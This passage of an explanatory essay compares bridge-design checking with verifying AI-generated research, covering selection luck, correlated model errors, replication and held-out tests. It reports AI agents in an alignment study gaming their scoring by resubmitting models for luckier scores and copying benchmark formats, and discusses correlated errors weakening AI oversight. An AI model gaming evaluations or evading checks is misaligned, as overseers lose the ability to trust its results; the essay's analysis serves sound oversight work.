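The agent also reported the best of 20 variants. Suppose that all 20 are equally good, so that their scores differ only by luck. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The winner would therefore beat the average variant by

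1.87 × 1.94 ≈ 3.6 points

without being any better. The claimed gain is 4 points.

The 3.6 is an upper estimate, because the agent tested every variant on the same questions. An unusually easy set raises all the scores together without favoring any variant. Luck can separate two variants only on questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong, so it has less effect when there are fewer of these questions. The table shows how far, on average, the top-scoring variant leads the average variant when all are equally good.

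| Variants tried | Fully independent scores | Two variants differ on 20% of questions | Two variants differ on 10% of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 points | 1.6 points | 1.2 points |
| 20 | 3.6 points | 2.6 points | 1.9 points |
| 100 | 4.9 points | 3.5 points | 2.5 points |

With 20 variants, then, luck could account for between about half and nine-tenths of the gain. If some variants really are better than others, that probably explains part of the winner's lead, and luck explains less. A gain of 4 points on these questions is therefore weak evidence for the claim, though the calculation doesn't refute it, and a test on fresh questions is worth running.

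A standard significance test that ignored the selection would make the result look stronger. If the variant and the baseline differ on 20% of the questions, the standard error of the gain is about 2 points, so a gain of 4 points is two standard errors. A single variant with no real advantage would gain that much only about 2% of the time, but the chance that at least one of 20 such variants would do so is up to 37%.

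To make this correction, the reader has to know how many variants the agent tried. If it tried 100 and the paper mentions only the winner, the reader can't tell that luck could account for up to 4.9 points. The number has to come from the agent's logs, and it should include attempts the agent abandoned early after a poor score.

### Where rough calculation stops

The beam calculation works because forces have to balance. Each end of the wall must carry half the load, whatever the computer reports. Many research results have no expected size to check against. Suppose an agent builds a new set of scenarios and finds that a model behaves deceptively in 12% of them. A reader can recount the cases and check the grading, but 3% or 40% would have looked just as plausible.

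Even when a rough estimate is available, a result that contradicts it may be correct. An engineer whose analysis shows a wall carrying half the expected shear has almost certainly found a mistake, because thousands of earlier walls obeyed the same rule. A researcher whose result is twice the expected size has probably found a mistake too, but this is less certain because research is supposed to turn up unexpected things. A reader can use the estimate to decide which results need a closer look, but it would be a mistake to reject every result that disagrees with it.

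A rough hand calculation also misses small errors. The beam calculation gave a bending moment about 12% away from the refined model's, so it could not have exposed a 5% error. In machine learning, a paper's main claim may be a 5% gain.

Rough checks are weakest against a long argument with one false step. A reader can try a theorem on small cases, and a single failure refutes it, but many successes may mean little. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, and a reader who tried all forty would probably believe that it always does. At n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. If the theorem is true and only its proof is faulty, small cases cannot reveal the error. Sampling the steps does not help much either, because if one of 200 steps is false, a reader who checks ten at random has a 5% chance of finding it.

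## Getting a second result from an independent model

A rough calculation can miss errors that are small or well hidden. To find them, someone has to work out the whole result again. The second result is useful only if it could have differed from the first, which depends on how much the two calculations have in common. British bridge engineers have written rules about this.

### The strictest bridge check

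The National Highways standard *Technical approval of highway structures* (2025) sorts structures on motorways and trunk roads into four categories. For Categories 0 and 1, which include simple bridges spanning less than 20 metres, another engineer checks the design and may belong to the design team. Category 2 requires a check by a separate team, which may work for the same firm. Category 3 requires a separate organisation. The designer proposes one, and the authority approving the structure must agree that it is competent.

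Category 3 covers complex structures that need sophisticated analysis or have any of 15 listed features. These include a span of more than 50 metres, an unconventional design and critical parts that are hard to inspect. The Florida footbridge had a span of 53 metres, which alone would have put it in Category 3.

The checker must build its own models and do its own analysis, and the designer and checker may not exchange calculation sheets. These rules apply in every category, and Category 3 adds the requirement that the checker come from a separate organisation. The checker may use a different method of analysis and is responsible for its own software. The two teams can work at the same time and may consult each other to make sure their results are comparable. If they can't settle a disagreement, they must tell the authority immediately. Construction can't start until the authority has accepted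 the certificates.

A newer edition had replaced this one by April 2026, but the rules on checking seem stable. Standards for Highways' *CG 300* (2021), an earlier edition, has the same wording on who does the checking and on separate models.

### What two checkers still share

Even in Category 3, the designer and the checker work from the same brief, which records all the criteria for the design. If the brief leaves out a load, both teams will probably leave it out. For a road tunnel, the brief also includes a diagram of the simplified structure that the analysis will use. If that structure is an unsuitable model, both firms could solve it correctly and agree. The checker also signs the brief and must report anything in it that needs to change, which gives some protection against this.

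A reviewer's brief can also be too narrow. According to the NTSB, an outside firm reviewed the Florida bridge with its own computer model, but the firm analysed only the completed bridge, not the stages of construction, when the span fell.

Both teams also apply the same design code. A second firm that applied the Norwegian shear rules to Sleipner's wall would have overestimated its strength just as the designers did. Collins and Vecchio avoided this error because their program calculated the strength of the concrete differently.

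They may also use the same software. CROSS reported a program with incorrect data for a steel section, and if both had used it, they would have got the same wrong answer. They have usually had similar training too, so they tend to simplify a structure in similar ways and worry about the same things.

The two results can become even less independent if the designer and checker consult each other. Suppose the designer's model gives a force of 900 kilonewtons and the checker's gives 700. If the checker assumes the mistake is in its own model, it will search that model until it finds something that raises the figure, and it may stop once the two agree.

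Research has similar degrees of independence, although no standard defines them. The table applies them to the example claim of a rise from 73% to 77%.

| Who repeats the work | What is new | Errors that can survive |
|---|---|---|
| The same agent reruns its code | only the run | faulty code, lucky selection, leaked questions |
| Another person runs the agent's code | operator and computer | the same errors, but an invented number should come to light |
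| A second copy of the same AI model writes new code from the paper's description | code | mistakes typical of that model, lucky selection, leaked questions |
| Another team uses a different AI model, new code and new questions | model, code, data and people | errors in the brief, in the shared literature or common to many AI models |

Anyone who describes a result as "independently replicated" should say which of these they mean. The check in the second row is useful and takes little effort, but it is roughly equivalent to running the Sleipner analysis again on another computer.

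### How many errors a check catches

The value of checking is hard to measure on real projects, since nobody can design the same building many times with and without a check. Researchers have simulated the comparison instead.

Stewart and Melchers modelled an engineer choosing a rafter for a steel portal frame, a type used in many warehouses. They added errors to the design task and then added checks. Checks that caught between 60% and 90% of errors improved the structure's reliability most, and two separate checks were often enough to nearly eliminate failures from human error. This is plausible because, if each check catches the same share of the errors that reach it, two checks at 60% leave 16% of the errors and two at 90% leave 1%.

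de Haan, Terwel and Al-Jibouri (2014), in *Design of a Human Reliability Assessment model for structural engineering*, simulated the design of a concrete beam in a Dutch office building. They divided the work into small tasks, such as consulting a rule or calculating a formula, and gave each task a probability of error. For a calculation that requires real thought, the probability was about 2%. For a routine one, it was about 1 in 39,000. At each task the program drew a random number to decide whether the engineer made a mistake. If so, it multiplied the result by an error of random size and passed the wrong value on to the next task.

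Without any checking, 78% of the designs were free of error, judged by the amount of steel in the top of the beam. This rose to 85% when designers checked their own work, and to 89% when a supervisor also checked it. Self-checking removed about a third of the faulty designs, and supervision removed about a quarter of the rest. Both shares are far below the 60% to 90% that worked best for Stewart and Melchers.

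But a check that misses most small errors can still prevent most failures. Supervision almost eliminated the most serious errors, designs with far too little steel. For an experienced designer, it cut the simulated failure probability from 1.1 to 0.3 per thousand for a beam in a frame, and from 5.2 to 1.0 per thousand for a single beam.

In the simulation, the supervisor compares the result with what seems realistic, without building a second model, and sends the design back if the result falls outside those limits. After two attempts, the program continues with the wrong value. This is closer to a rough hand check than to a Category 3 check, so the 89% should not be read as the yield of an independent model.

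Both studies report model results, not field data. De Haan and colleagues call their error probabilities quite subjective and consider the results useful only for comparing one design process with another. Applying any of these percentages to research papers would be a mistake, but the question of whether a second check finds the errors that the first one missed applies there too.

### When both checkers miss the same errors

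Suppose a reader receives 100 AI-generated claims, of which 10 are wrong. A check catches 80% of the wrong claims and never rejects a correct one. After one check, 2 wrong claims remain. If a second check is independent of the first, it catches 80% of those too:

10 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.4

On average, fewer than one wrong claim in 200 gets through.

Now suppose that 15% of the errors are invisible to both checks, perhaps because both checkers hold the same false belief. Each check still catches 80% of all errors, so taken alone it looks as good as before. Of the 10 errors, 1.5 are invisible. Each check has to catch 8 of the other 8.5, or about 94%, and misses about 6%. The two checks together leave

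1.5 + 8.5 × 0.06 × 0.06 ≈ 1.5

errors, nearly four times as many as independent checks. If the first check has missed an error, the second now misses it about three times in four.

| Share of errors invisible to every check | Left after one check | Left after two | Left after three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 5% | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 15% | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
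| 20% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The third check catches almost no further errors once the shared blind spot is large. A worse checker with different blind spots can be a better choice. If the second check catches only half the errors but misses them independently of the first, it leaves 2 × 0.5 = 1 error, compared with 1.5 for the checker that catches 80% and shares the blind spot. An independent check that catches only a quarter of errors does about as well as the 80% checker.

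Two checkers can be correlated without any shared belief, simply because some errors are harder to see than others. Eckhardt and Lee worked this out for computer programs in 1985. If q is the probability that a checker misses a given error, and q varies from one error to the next, then the probability that two separate checkers both miss a randomly chosen error is

(average of q)² + variance of q

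Suppose that half the errors are easy, so that each checker misses 5% of them, and half are hard, so that each misses 35%. The average miss rate is still 20%, but it now varies between errors, with a variance of 0.15² = 0.0225. Both checkers therefore miss an error with probability 0.2² + 0.0225 = 6.25%, and about 0.6 of every 10 errors remain instead of 0.4. Two teams with no contact would still show this effect, because the same errors are hard for both.

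### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The best-known test of independence comes from software. Some engineers had proposed making critical systems safer by having several teams write the same program separately and deciding each answer by a vote among the programs. This depends on the programs failing at different times.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson accepted a program only after it passed 200 tests.

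They then ran every program on a million random inputs. Six of the programs never failed, and the others nearly always gave the right answer. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the inputs, about ten times as many as expected if the programs failed independently. On a few inputs, as many as eight failed. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence with high confidence.

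Keeping the teams apart did not prevent their programs from failing on the same inputs, even though the programmers had not copied from one another. Some had made equivalent mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem, such as the geometry of points that lie on a line. Other mistakes were unrelated but happened to show up on the same awkward inputs.

The programmers were students working from a single specification, and professional teams with better methods may well have shown a smaller effect. But professionals would probably still find some parts of a problem harder than others, and some variation in difficulty is enough to produce common failures.

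In the experiment, a second program would still have revealed most of the first one's failures, because joint failures were rare compared with single ones. But its results rule out multiplying the two failure rates to estimate how often both programs fail. If two programs each fail once in a thousand cases, we can't conclude that they fail together once in a million.

### Language models with the same mistakes

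AI systems that check each other have more in common than Knight and Leveson's students did. They learn from much of the same text and are trained with similar methods, so they can make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues' 2025 paper *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, two models that chose at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time.

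Models from the same company or with the same architecture tended to err together. More worryingly, larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, published by Goel and colleagues in the same year, corrected for the agreement that high accuracy alone produces and also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. When Goel and colleagues used models as judges, the judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them.

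Replication is most dangerous when two AI systems report the same false result, because the reader takes their agreement as confirmation. If one reports a gain of 4 points and the other a loss of 2, the reader at least knows that something is wrong.

These measurements probably exaggerate the correlation, because some test questions have a wrong answer in the key, and good models that answer them correctly are all marked wrong together. Research is also very different from multiple-choice questions. It gives two systems far more ways to be wrong differently, but also many more steps at which they can make the same bad assumption. The models in both papers are older than today's, which make fewer mistakes on such questions. The trend in both papers suggests that the remaining mistakes overlap more than before, but this would need to be measured.

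A reader should not assume that two AI systems are independent just because they have different brand names, though using systems from two developers is still better than using systems from one.

### Many studies with one flaw

Correlation matters even more when someone combines many results into one conclusion. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute consider a developer that uses AI agents to study whether its next model is safe. The agents produce many experiments, and people or agents then combine the evidence into an overall estimate of the risk. The researchers argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if every study is sound within its stated uncertainty.

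Their reason is that the studies' uncertainties are correlated. The studies share assumptions and methods, and the agents that produce them may share weights (the numbers a model learns in training), training data and training processes. Human researchers share biases too, but agents add new sources of correlation, and they can produce so many studies that nobody can keep track of what depends on what.

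Suppose ten experiments each have a 20% chance of wrongly suggesting that a model is safe. If they are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if there is a 5% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption, the chance that all ten mislead is at least 5%, and the reader would see the same ten papers in either case.

Bowkis and colleagues base this argument on how AI systems are built, not on measurements. The direction of their conclusion seems right and fits what Kim and Goel found, but nobody can derive a number from it. How much shared weights matter probably depends on the task. Two copies of one model will both add up a column correctly, but they may share a misconception when judging whether an experiment measures deception. The argument is strongest for tasks like the latter, which lack clear criteria for success.

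They also expect agents to make "alien" mistakes, which do not resemble human ones. For example, an agent testing a model for deceptive scheming might give a file a name that reveals the test to the model, which a human researcher is unlikely to do. If people and AI systems make different mistakes, a person would seem to be a good second check on an AI system, like the weaker but independent checker in the example above.

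Developers train AI systems on human approval, and Bowkis and colleagues point out that this removes the mistakes people notice and leaves those they don't. A human reviewer may therefore miss the errors that remain. Replicating the work is likely to be a more useful check than reading the paper, because training favors text that looks right to readers but has much less influence on the result of someone else's experiment.

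### Confirmation through citation

*Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) describes how AI systems could make a claim appear to have a second result when it has none. One system publishes a claim. A second system cites that paper as earlier evidence and repeats the claim in its own conclusions. A third system finds both papers and counts two sources. Chauhan calls this replication laundering, because the claim seems to have been replicated although nobody has run another experiment.

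In a related problem, "ghost evidence accumulation", several AI systems read the same human-written papers, which overrepresent positive results, and each finds some support for the same false hypothesis. Later systems cite these outputs as if they were independent. This can happen even when no paper is fraudulent and each system fairly summarizes what it could find.

Chauhan gives the example of ego depletion, the theory that self-control is a limited supply that runs down with use. Many early studies supported it, but a large preregistered replication across several laboratories found little effect. An AI system that retrieved only the early studies could propose new treatments based on the theory and cite plenty of genuine papers. A second system from another developer would probably make the same proposal if it searched the same papers, much as two engineers can make the same error by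 following the same building code.

The evidence for this is uneven. Chauhan cites a report that 51 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference, contained 100 invented references, and a study in which three chatbots used 84 of 93 retracted articles on stem cells in their answers. These show that bad references get into papers and answers, but not that AI systems then confirm each other's claims. Chauhan concedes that replication laundering has structural support but no direct evidence. Chauhan also estimates that an automated research process amplifies the literature's bias 2.18 times, by multiplying three assumed factors (1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2). The estimate illustrates the mechanism and shouldn't be quoted as a measurement.

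For a single claim, a simple defence is to follow each citation back to an experiment and count experiments instead of papers. If five papers report that the example method raises accuracy by 4 points, and all five lead back to the agent's original 500 questions, they count as one result. A replication that used new code on the same 500 questions doesn't add a second result either, because it tests the code again but collects no new data.

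### Replicating an AI result

The bridge rules suggest starting a replication with a brief that states the question, the method and the criterion for success. For the example claim, the criterion could be the 2-point gain on fresh questions that was proposed earlier. Before the replication starts, someone who will not take part in it should check whether the brief leaves anything out, because any error in it will carry over into the replication.

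The reader then decides what to withhold from the replicators. They need the description of the method and enough detail to build it, but they should not see the original code, the logs, the agent's discussion of its results or the 77% result. A replicator who knows the target will look for a bug after getting 73%, but will probably stop looking after getting 77%. If the replicator is an AI agent with internet access, it may find the original paper, so someone has to block that access or read its search history afterwards. Questions about the method should go through a third person who keeps a record. If the replicators can't build the method from the description, that is also a useful finding.

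Five things can vary:

- The model family. An AI system from a different developer does the work, or a person does it without AI.
- The code. The replicators write it from the description and reuse none of the original.
- The data. New questions, ideally from a different source.
- The method. A different way of answering the same question, such as blind grading by people where the original used an AI grader.
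- The human. Someone with no stake in the result decides the doubtful cases, for example whether an incomplete answer counts as correct.

Changing everything at once gives the greatest independence, so agreement between the results is then the best evidence. But if the results disagree, nobody can tell why. A second full derivation may also take as much work as the first, so it makes sense to proceed in stages and stop when one fails. The table assumes that the baseline scores 73% throughout.

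| Original code, original questions | New code, original questions | Both programs, fresh questions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 77% | about 77% | about 77% | the gain is real, unless both versions share an error |
| about 77% | about 77% | about 73% | the gain came from lucky selection or leaked questions |
| about 77% | about 73% | not yet worth running | the original code does something the paper does not describe, or the new code has a bug |
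| about 73% | not yet worth running | not yet worth running | the agent invented the number, or the result varies from run to run |

Two correct versions of the same method may disagree on some of the 500 questions just because training involves chance, so a small difference is weak evidence of an error. The replicators should decide beforehand how large a difference they will investigate.

How much an agreement is worth depends on how easily a wrong claim could have passed. Suppose the reader gives the claim a 50% chance of being right, and a right claim passes the replication nine times in ten. If the replication is independent enough that a wrong claim passes only one time in ten, a pass raises the chance to

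0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 90%

If the replicators share so much with the original agent that a wrong claim passes six times in ten, a pass raises it only to

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 60%

A failed replication lowers the chance to 10% in the first case and to 20% in the second, so a disagreement remains informative even between checkers that have a lot in common.

A reader can roughly estimate how much two checkers' blind spots overlap by planting errors. Suppose two AI systems check the same 40 claims, each containing a known mistake, and each system catches 80% of the mistakes. If their misses are independent, they should both miss about 1.6 of the mistakes (40 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they both miss the same 6, the shared blind spot is probably around 15%, as in the example above, and a third system of the same kind won't help much. This works only to the extent that the planted errors resemble real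 ones, and people tend to plant errors they know how to find.

When the results disagree, the two sides should open their code and records to each other and look for the first step at which their numbers differ. For the example claim, they could start with the questions that only one program answered correctly, and check whether the difference lies in the model's answer or in the grading. They should not take a vote, because three AI systems can outvote one when they share a mistake, as several of Knight and Leveson's programs did on the difficult inputs. They should not average the results either, since the average of a right number and a wrong number is wrong. If they can't resolve the disagreement, a person they named before the replication began should decide. By then both sides have seen each other's work, so any further independent check has to come from someone who hasn't.

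## Testing the result itself

Two independent derivations can still share a wrong assumption. A load test avoids this problem because a finished structure's response to a known load does not depend on anyone's calculations.

According to the Transportation Research Board's *Primer on Bridge Load Testing* (2019), testing a new bridge before it opened was once a critical step in construction, and bridges in Serbia, Switzerland and France collapsed during their tests. As calculation improved, engineers relied on tests less. Today they often test older structures whose strength they cannot calculate, for instance because the drawings are lost. Under Highways England's standard for motorways and trunk roads, *Load testing for bridge assessment* (2019), engineers may test a bridge only after the best available calculations have failed to show that it is strong enough.

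### How engineers run a load test

A diagnostic test uses moderate loads to correct the engineers' model of the structure. In 2008, Slovenian engineers put 48 overloaded trucks on the country's tallest viaduct. *Bridge load testing for assessment* (Bertola, Bhowmick and colleagues, 2025) reports that this was still less than 70% of the design load. A proof test uses heavier loads to show directly that the structure can carry the required load. The commentary in the American Concrete Institute's *Load Testing of Concrete Structures* (2023) advises all parties to agree beforehand on where to load the structure, how much load to use, the procedure and the limits for passing.

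Kesner, Larosche and Ziehl, in *Load Testing*, set out the loads that the 2019 American concrete code prescribes. For an ordinary floor, the largest is usually

1.0 Dw + 1.1 Ds + 1.6 L

where Dw is the structure's own weight, Ds the weight of whatever is fixed to it and L the live load. Suppose a slab weighs 5 kilonewtons per square metre, its finishes weigh 1, and it has to carry 4 of people and furniture. The test load is 5 + 1.1 + 6.4 = 12.5. The slab and finishes already supply 6, so the testers add 6.5, equal to a layer of water 66 centimetres deep. A new design would have to hold 1.2 × 6 + 1.6 × 4 = 13.6, so the test reaches 92% of the design load.

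The testers add the load in at least four roughly equal steps, as Construction Specifier's *Weighty Matters* describes. They leave it in place for 24 hours, measure the sag, remove the load and measure again a day later. The slab passes if it shows no sign of failure and keeps at most a quarter of its maximum sag. The maximum must also stay below 1/180 of the span, although engineers may waive that limit. A 9-metre slab that sagged 20 millimetres may therefore keep up to 5 millimetres of that sag. If it keeps more, the concrete has probably cracked or the steel has stretched permanently.

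*Load Testing of Concrete Structures* (Tumialan, Galati and Nanni, 2014) describes a load test on a football stadium from the early 1930s, whose seating slabs had cracked internally. The engineers stacked plastic drums on the seating and filled them with water. They could not load every row, so they calculated which pattern of drums would produce the same forces in the tested rows as loading every row would. The seating passed, but an error in that calculation could have made the test too easy.

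For bridges, the American manual that the Transportation Research Board describes sets a basic test load of 1.40 times the vehicle the bridge must carry, including an allowance for bouncing. The factor rises by 10% if the bridge is in poor condition and by another 10% if it has no alternative path for the load when one part fails. For such a bridge, a 30-tonne truck and a bouncing allowance of one third, the target is

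30 × 1.33 × 1.40 × 1.20 ≈ 67 tonnes

The testers start with a weight that the bridge carries regularly. At each step, they close at most a third of the gap to the target weight. One truck crosses at a crawl along marked lines, and then two cross side by side. After each step, engineers read the sensors and look for damage. The engineer watching the measurements must be in direct contact with the person who controls the load.

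Engineers also decide in advance when to stop a test. A German guideline for concrete buildings, which the Board gives as a reference, sets the limit at 0.5 millimetres for a new crack and 0.3 millimetres of widening for an old one. Another warning is non-linear behaviour, where a load step moves the bridge more than the previous, equal step did. Reaching any one limit ends the test, even if the bridge has not reached its target load. If the bridge shows distress before reaching that load, engineers credit it with only 88% of the load it carried.

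The limits for passing are partly a matter of convention. Bertola and colleagues report that Italian engineers accept a lasting sag of up to 5% of the maximum, and Indian railway engineers up to 15%. The American limit is 25%.

### What survival proves

A structure that survives a load is at least that strong, which rules out the weakest possibilities. Suppose engineers believe that a beam's strength follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The chance that it is below 90 is then 31%, and the chance that it is below 80 is 16%. If the beam survives a load of 80, the chance that its strength is below 90 becomes

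(0.309 − 0.159) / (1 − 0.159) ≈ 18%

The beam is no stronger after a successful test, but Faber, Val and Stewart explain in *Proof load testing for bridge assessment and upgrading* that the test increases reliability by reducing the uncertainty about strength.

| Test load | Chance that the beam fails the test | Chance that its strength is below 90 if it survives |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2% | 29% |
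| 70 | 7% | 26% |
| 80 | 16% | 18% |
| 90 | 31% | 0% |

Engineers learn almost nothing from a load of 60, because nearly every beam would survive it. A load of 90 settles the question but breaks almost a third of the beams. The Transportation Research Board suggests weighing the value of the information against the cost of the test, including the risk of collapse, when choosing the load.

Research usually has the advantage here, because a hard test does not damage a method that fails it. A reader therefore has little reason to choose an easy test.

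### What a load test can miss

The calculation for the beam covers one load in one place. A bridge that holds a truck at mid-span may still be too weak near a support. Testing every part is often impractical. Tumialan and colleagues report that engineers tested 20 of the 1,400 cracked beams that had been strengthened with carbon fibre in a parking garage.

A proof test result also becomes less reliable as steel corrodes and traffic grows heavier. In Italy, passing a proof test allows a bridge to carry traffic for at most 60 days, while engineers carry out a conventional safety check.

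A proof test can leave hidden damage that later causes a sudden collapse under permitted traffic, so Highways England requires frequent inspections after the test.

Brittle failure is the most serious gap in load testing because the stopping rules may not catch it. In a shear test, the bridge may respond normally to every load step until it breaks. The Indian highway standards body (IRC, 2014) says engineers rarely test bridges for shear because they have no reliable method. Sleipner's wall failed in shear during what was in effect a load test.

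### Putting a load on a research claim

The mildest test of the example claim, a rise from 73% to 77%, is to rerun the agent's code on the original 500 questions. This is like testing a bridge with its everyday traffic, because the claim is already based on those questions. The first serious test is to run the code on new questions.

When a claim is about a physical thing, a laboratory can run something very close to a load test. If an AI system proposes a concrete mix with a strength of 60 newtons per square millimetre, technicians can cast 20 cylinders and crush them. The load at which they break doesn't depend on how persuasive the paper is. A strength below 60 is harder to interpret than one that meets the claim, because the recipe may have left out a step that mattered.

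Using a method in practice tests it under the widest range of conditions, and a company can increase that use in steps, as engineers do when they load a structure. It could send 1% of its customers' questions to the new method, then 10%, then all of them. Before starting, it would decide when to stop, for example if the new method had a higher error rate than the old one in a random sample. Customers' questions have no answer key, so people would have to grade the sample.

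These tests do not suit every claim. A mathematical proof must be checked step by step, which a computer can sometimes do, and some properties of AI systems cannot be tested directly.

### How many trials a test needs

A test with too few questions will often miss a real gain. The usual convention is to allow a 5% chance of declaring a difference where there is none, and to ask for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. If each method answers its own set of questions, the number needed per method is about

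7.85 × (0.73 × 0.27 + 0.77 × 0.23) / 0.04² ≈ 1,840

The 7.85 comes from the two chosen percentages, the bracket measures how much the scores vary by chance, and 0.04 is the gain. With 500 questions for each method, the test would detect a real gain of 4 points about 31% of the time. Detecting a gain of 2 points would take about 7,500 questions for each method, because halving the gain roughly quadruples the number needed.

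The test requires fewer questions if both methods answer the same ones. If the methods differ on 20% of the questions, as assumed earlier, about 970 shared questions are enough.

Safety claims often take another form, namely that something bad never happened. Suppose a model gives no dangerous answer in 60 independent trials. If its true failure rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no failure would be

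0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 4.6%

If a model gives no dangerous answers in 60 trials, its true rate of dangerous answers could still be just under 5%, at 95% confidence. If people ask it 10,000 such questions a day, that rate would produce almost 500 dangerous answers daily. As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible failure rate is 3 divided by the number of trials without a failure. Showing that a model fails less than once in 1,000 times therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing that it fails less than once in a million takes about 3 million.

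The trials also have to be independent. Sixty rewordings of one request may test little more than a single trial does.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

Some AI-generated research already faces tests of this kind. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, examines whether AI agents can find training methods that make other models behave better. The AI developer Anthropic published the study in August 2026. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

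They tackled ten failures, one at a time:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's stated belief
- compliance with jailbreaks, which disguise harmful requests
- prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it processes
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- violation of privacy
- reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of success
- concealing uncertainty

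For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method and described it in a short paper before there were any results. A monitoring model checked the code, and the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks). The agents saw the scores but never the test questions.

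The score measured the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that a method closed. A model that improved from 60% to 80%, for example, closed half the gap. The program combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. Chen and colleagues report that the best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking.

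These are the test scores that the agents were trying to raise. The first outside test was a held-out benchmark that the agents never saw, with the operating system blocking their access to its data. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on this benchmark. The researchers then used the held-out scores to choose among the leading methods, so they needed a different final test for the methods they chose. They used Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents scenarios, talks to the model under test and grades its worst behavior. The chosen methods beat the untrained model for almost every failure and conversation length. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

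This is good evidence that most of the improvements are real, but the evidence that the models lost nothing in exchange is weaker. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced general ability, but with 200 to 300 questions per test, their check could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. The models probably did get worse at following instructions. Their scores for this fell in all ten cases, in five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop alone is within the noise, but chance would produce ten drops out of ten only about once in 1,000 times, or once in 32 if one counts only the five different models involved.

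### The comparison with human ideas

The study also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, each with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and a paper on one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and their proposals covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

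Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, while the researchers had only about four ideas for each failure. If all the ideas were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, the best of 150 would still beat the best of four by about 1.6 standard deviations on average. The comparison therefore shows that agents can search many ideas quickly, but not that their typical idea is better than a researcher's.

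Chen and colleagues state other limits too. The results cover only failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and these measures are proxies for how a model behaves in real use. Nobody tested whether the improvements would last if the model were later trained extensively on other tasks. The participants may not have represented the strongest researchers, since people at leading laboratories may have had more time and resources.

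### Where the comparison with load tests fails

A load test acts on the structure itself, while a benchmark score is usually a stand-in for what the reader cares about, such as whether a model will deceive people in real conversations. Load tests involve a stand-in too, since a few trucks on marked lines represent decades of traffic. But a bridge that carries 67 tonnes will carry 40 tonnes in the same position, as long as the test did no damage. Passing a hard test doesn't guarantee that a model will pass an easier one. For example, a model that refuses 60 elaborate requests for help with a weapon may agree to a clumsy one.

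Using several different tests helps. When the agents in Anthropic's study optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others, so the main runs used three to five benchmarks from different sources. The jailbreak set, for example, hid harmful requests in three ways.

Unlike a beam, a researcher can fit the work to the test, as with published criteria. The study found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same model for another chance at a higher score. In ten, an agent built training data that copied a benchmark's format, although it had never seen the questions. Copying formats never produced a top-three result, but one lucky resubmission did. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so a system that tried harder might do better.

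According to Construction Specifier, engineers may sometimes retest a concrete structure that fails, but its lasting sag must then stay below a tenth of its maximum sag, instead of a quarter. Anyone who lets an AI agent resubmit a method similarly needs a stricter limit for the second attempt.

### Tests that someone else keeps

Keeping the test questions secret works best when someone other than the researcher holds them and when the hidden test differs clearly from the ones the researcher works with. In Anthropic's study, the hidden test for jailbreaks used another kind of attack and another grader, but the one for power seeking used different games from the same collection the agents had trained for. Many of the hidden benchmarks had also been published, so the agents' underlying model could have been trained on them. Unpublished questions would be safer.

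Even a secret test loses value with use, because researchers learn something about the questions from every reported score. In a later experiment in Anthropic's study, for example, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best scored 65% on alignment, close to the released model's 72%. But the agent was optimising its score on the Petri audit, which had been the final test in the main experiment, so the 65% is weaker evidence than the earlier Petri results.

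The keeper can slow this down by reporting only whether a method passed, but luck still accumulates. Under the criterion proposed earlier, a method with no real advantage has about a 2% chance of beating the baseline by 2 points on 2,000 fresh questions. If an agent submits 50 such methods, the chance that at least one passes is up to

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

The keeper should therefore limit the number of submissions and raise the required gain to match. For ten submissions, requiring a gain of 2.9 points instead of 2 keeps the overall chance of a false pass at about 2%. However, a method with a real gain of 4 points would then fail about 14% of the time, compared with 2% before. If the test were doubled to 4,000 questions, a required gain of about 2 points would give the same protection against false passes, and a method with a real gain of 4 points would almost always pass. After the tenth submission,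 the keeper would need new questions.

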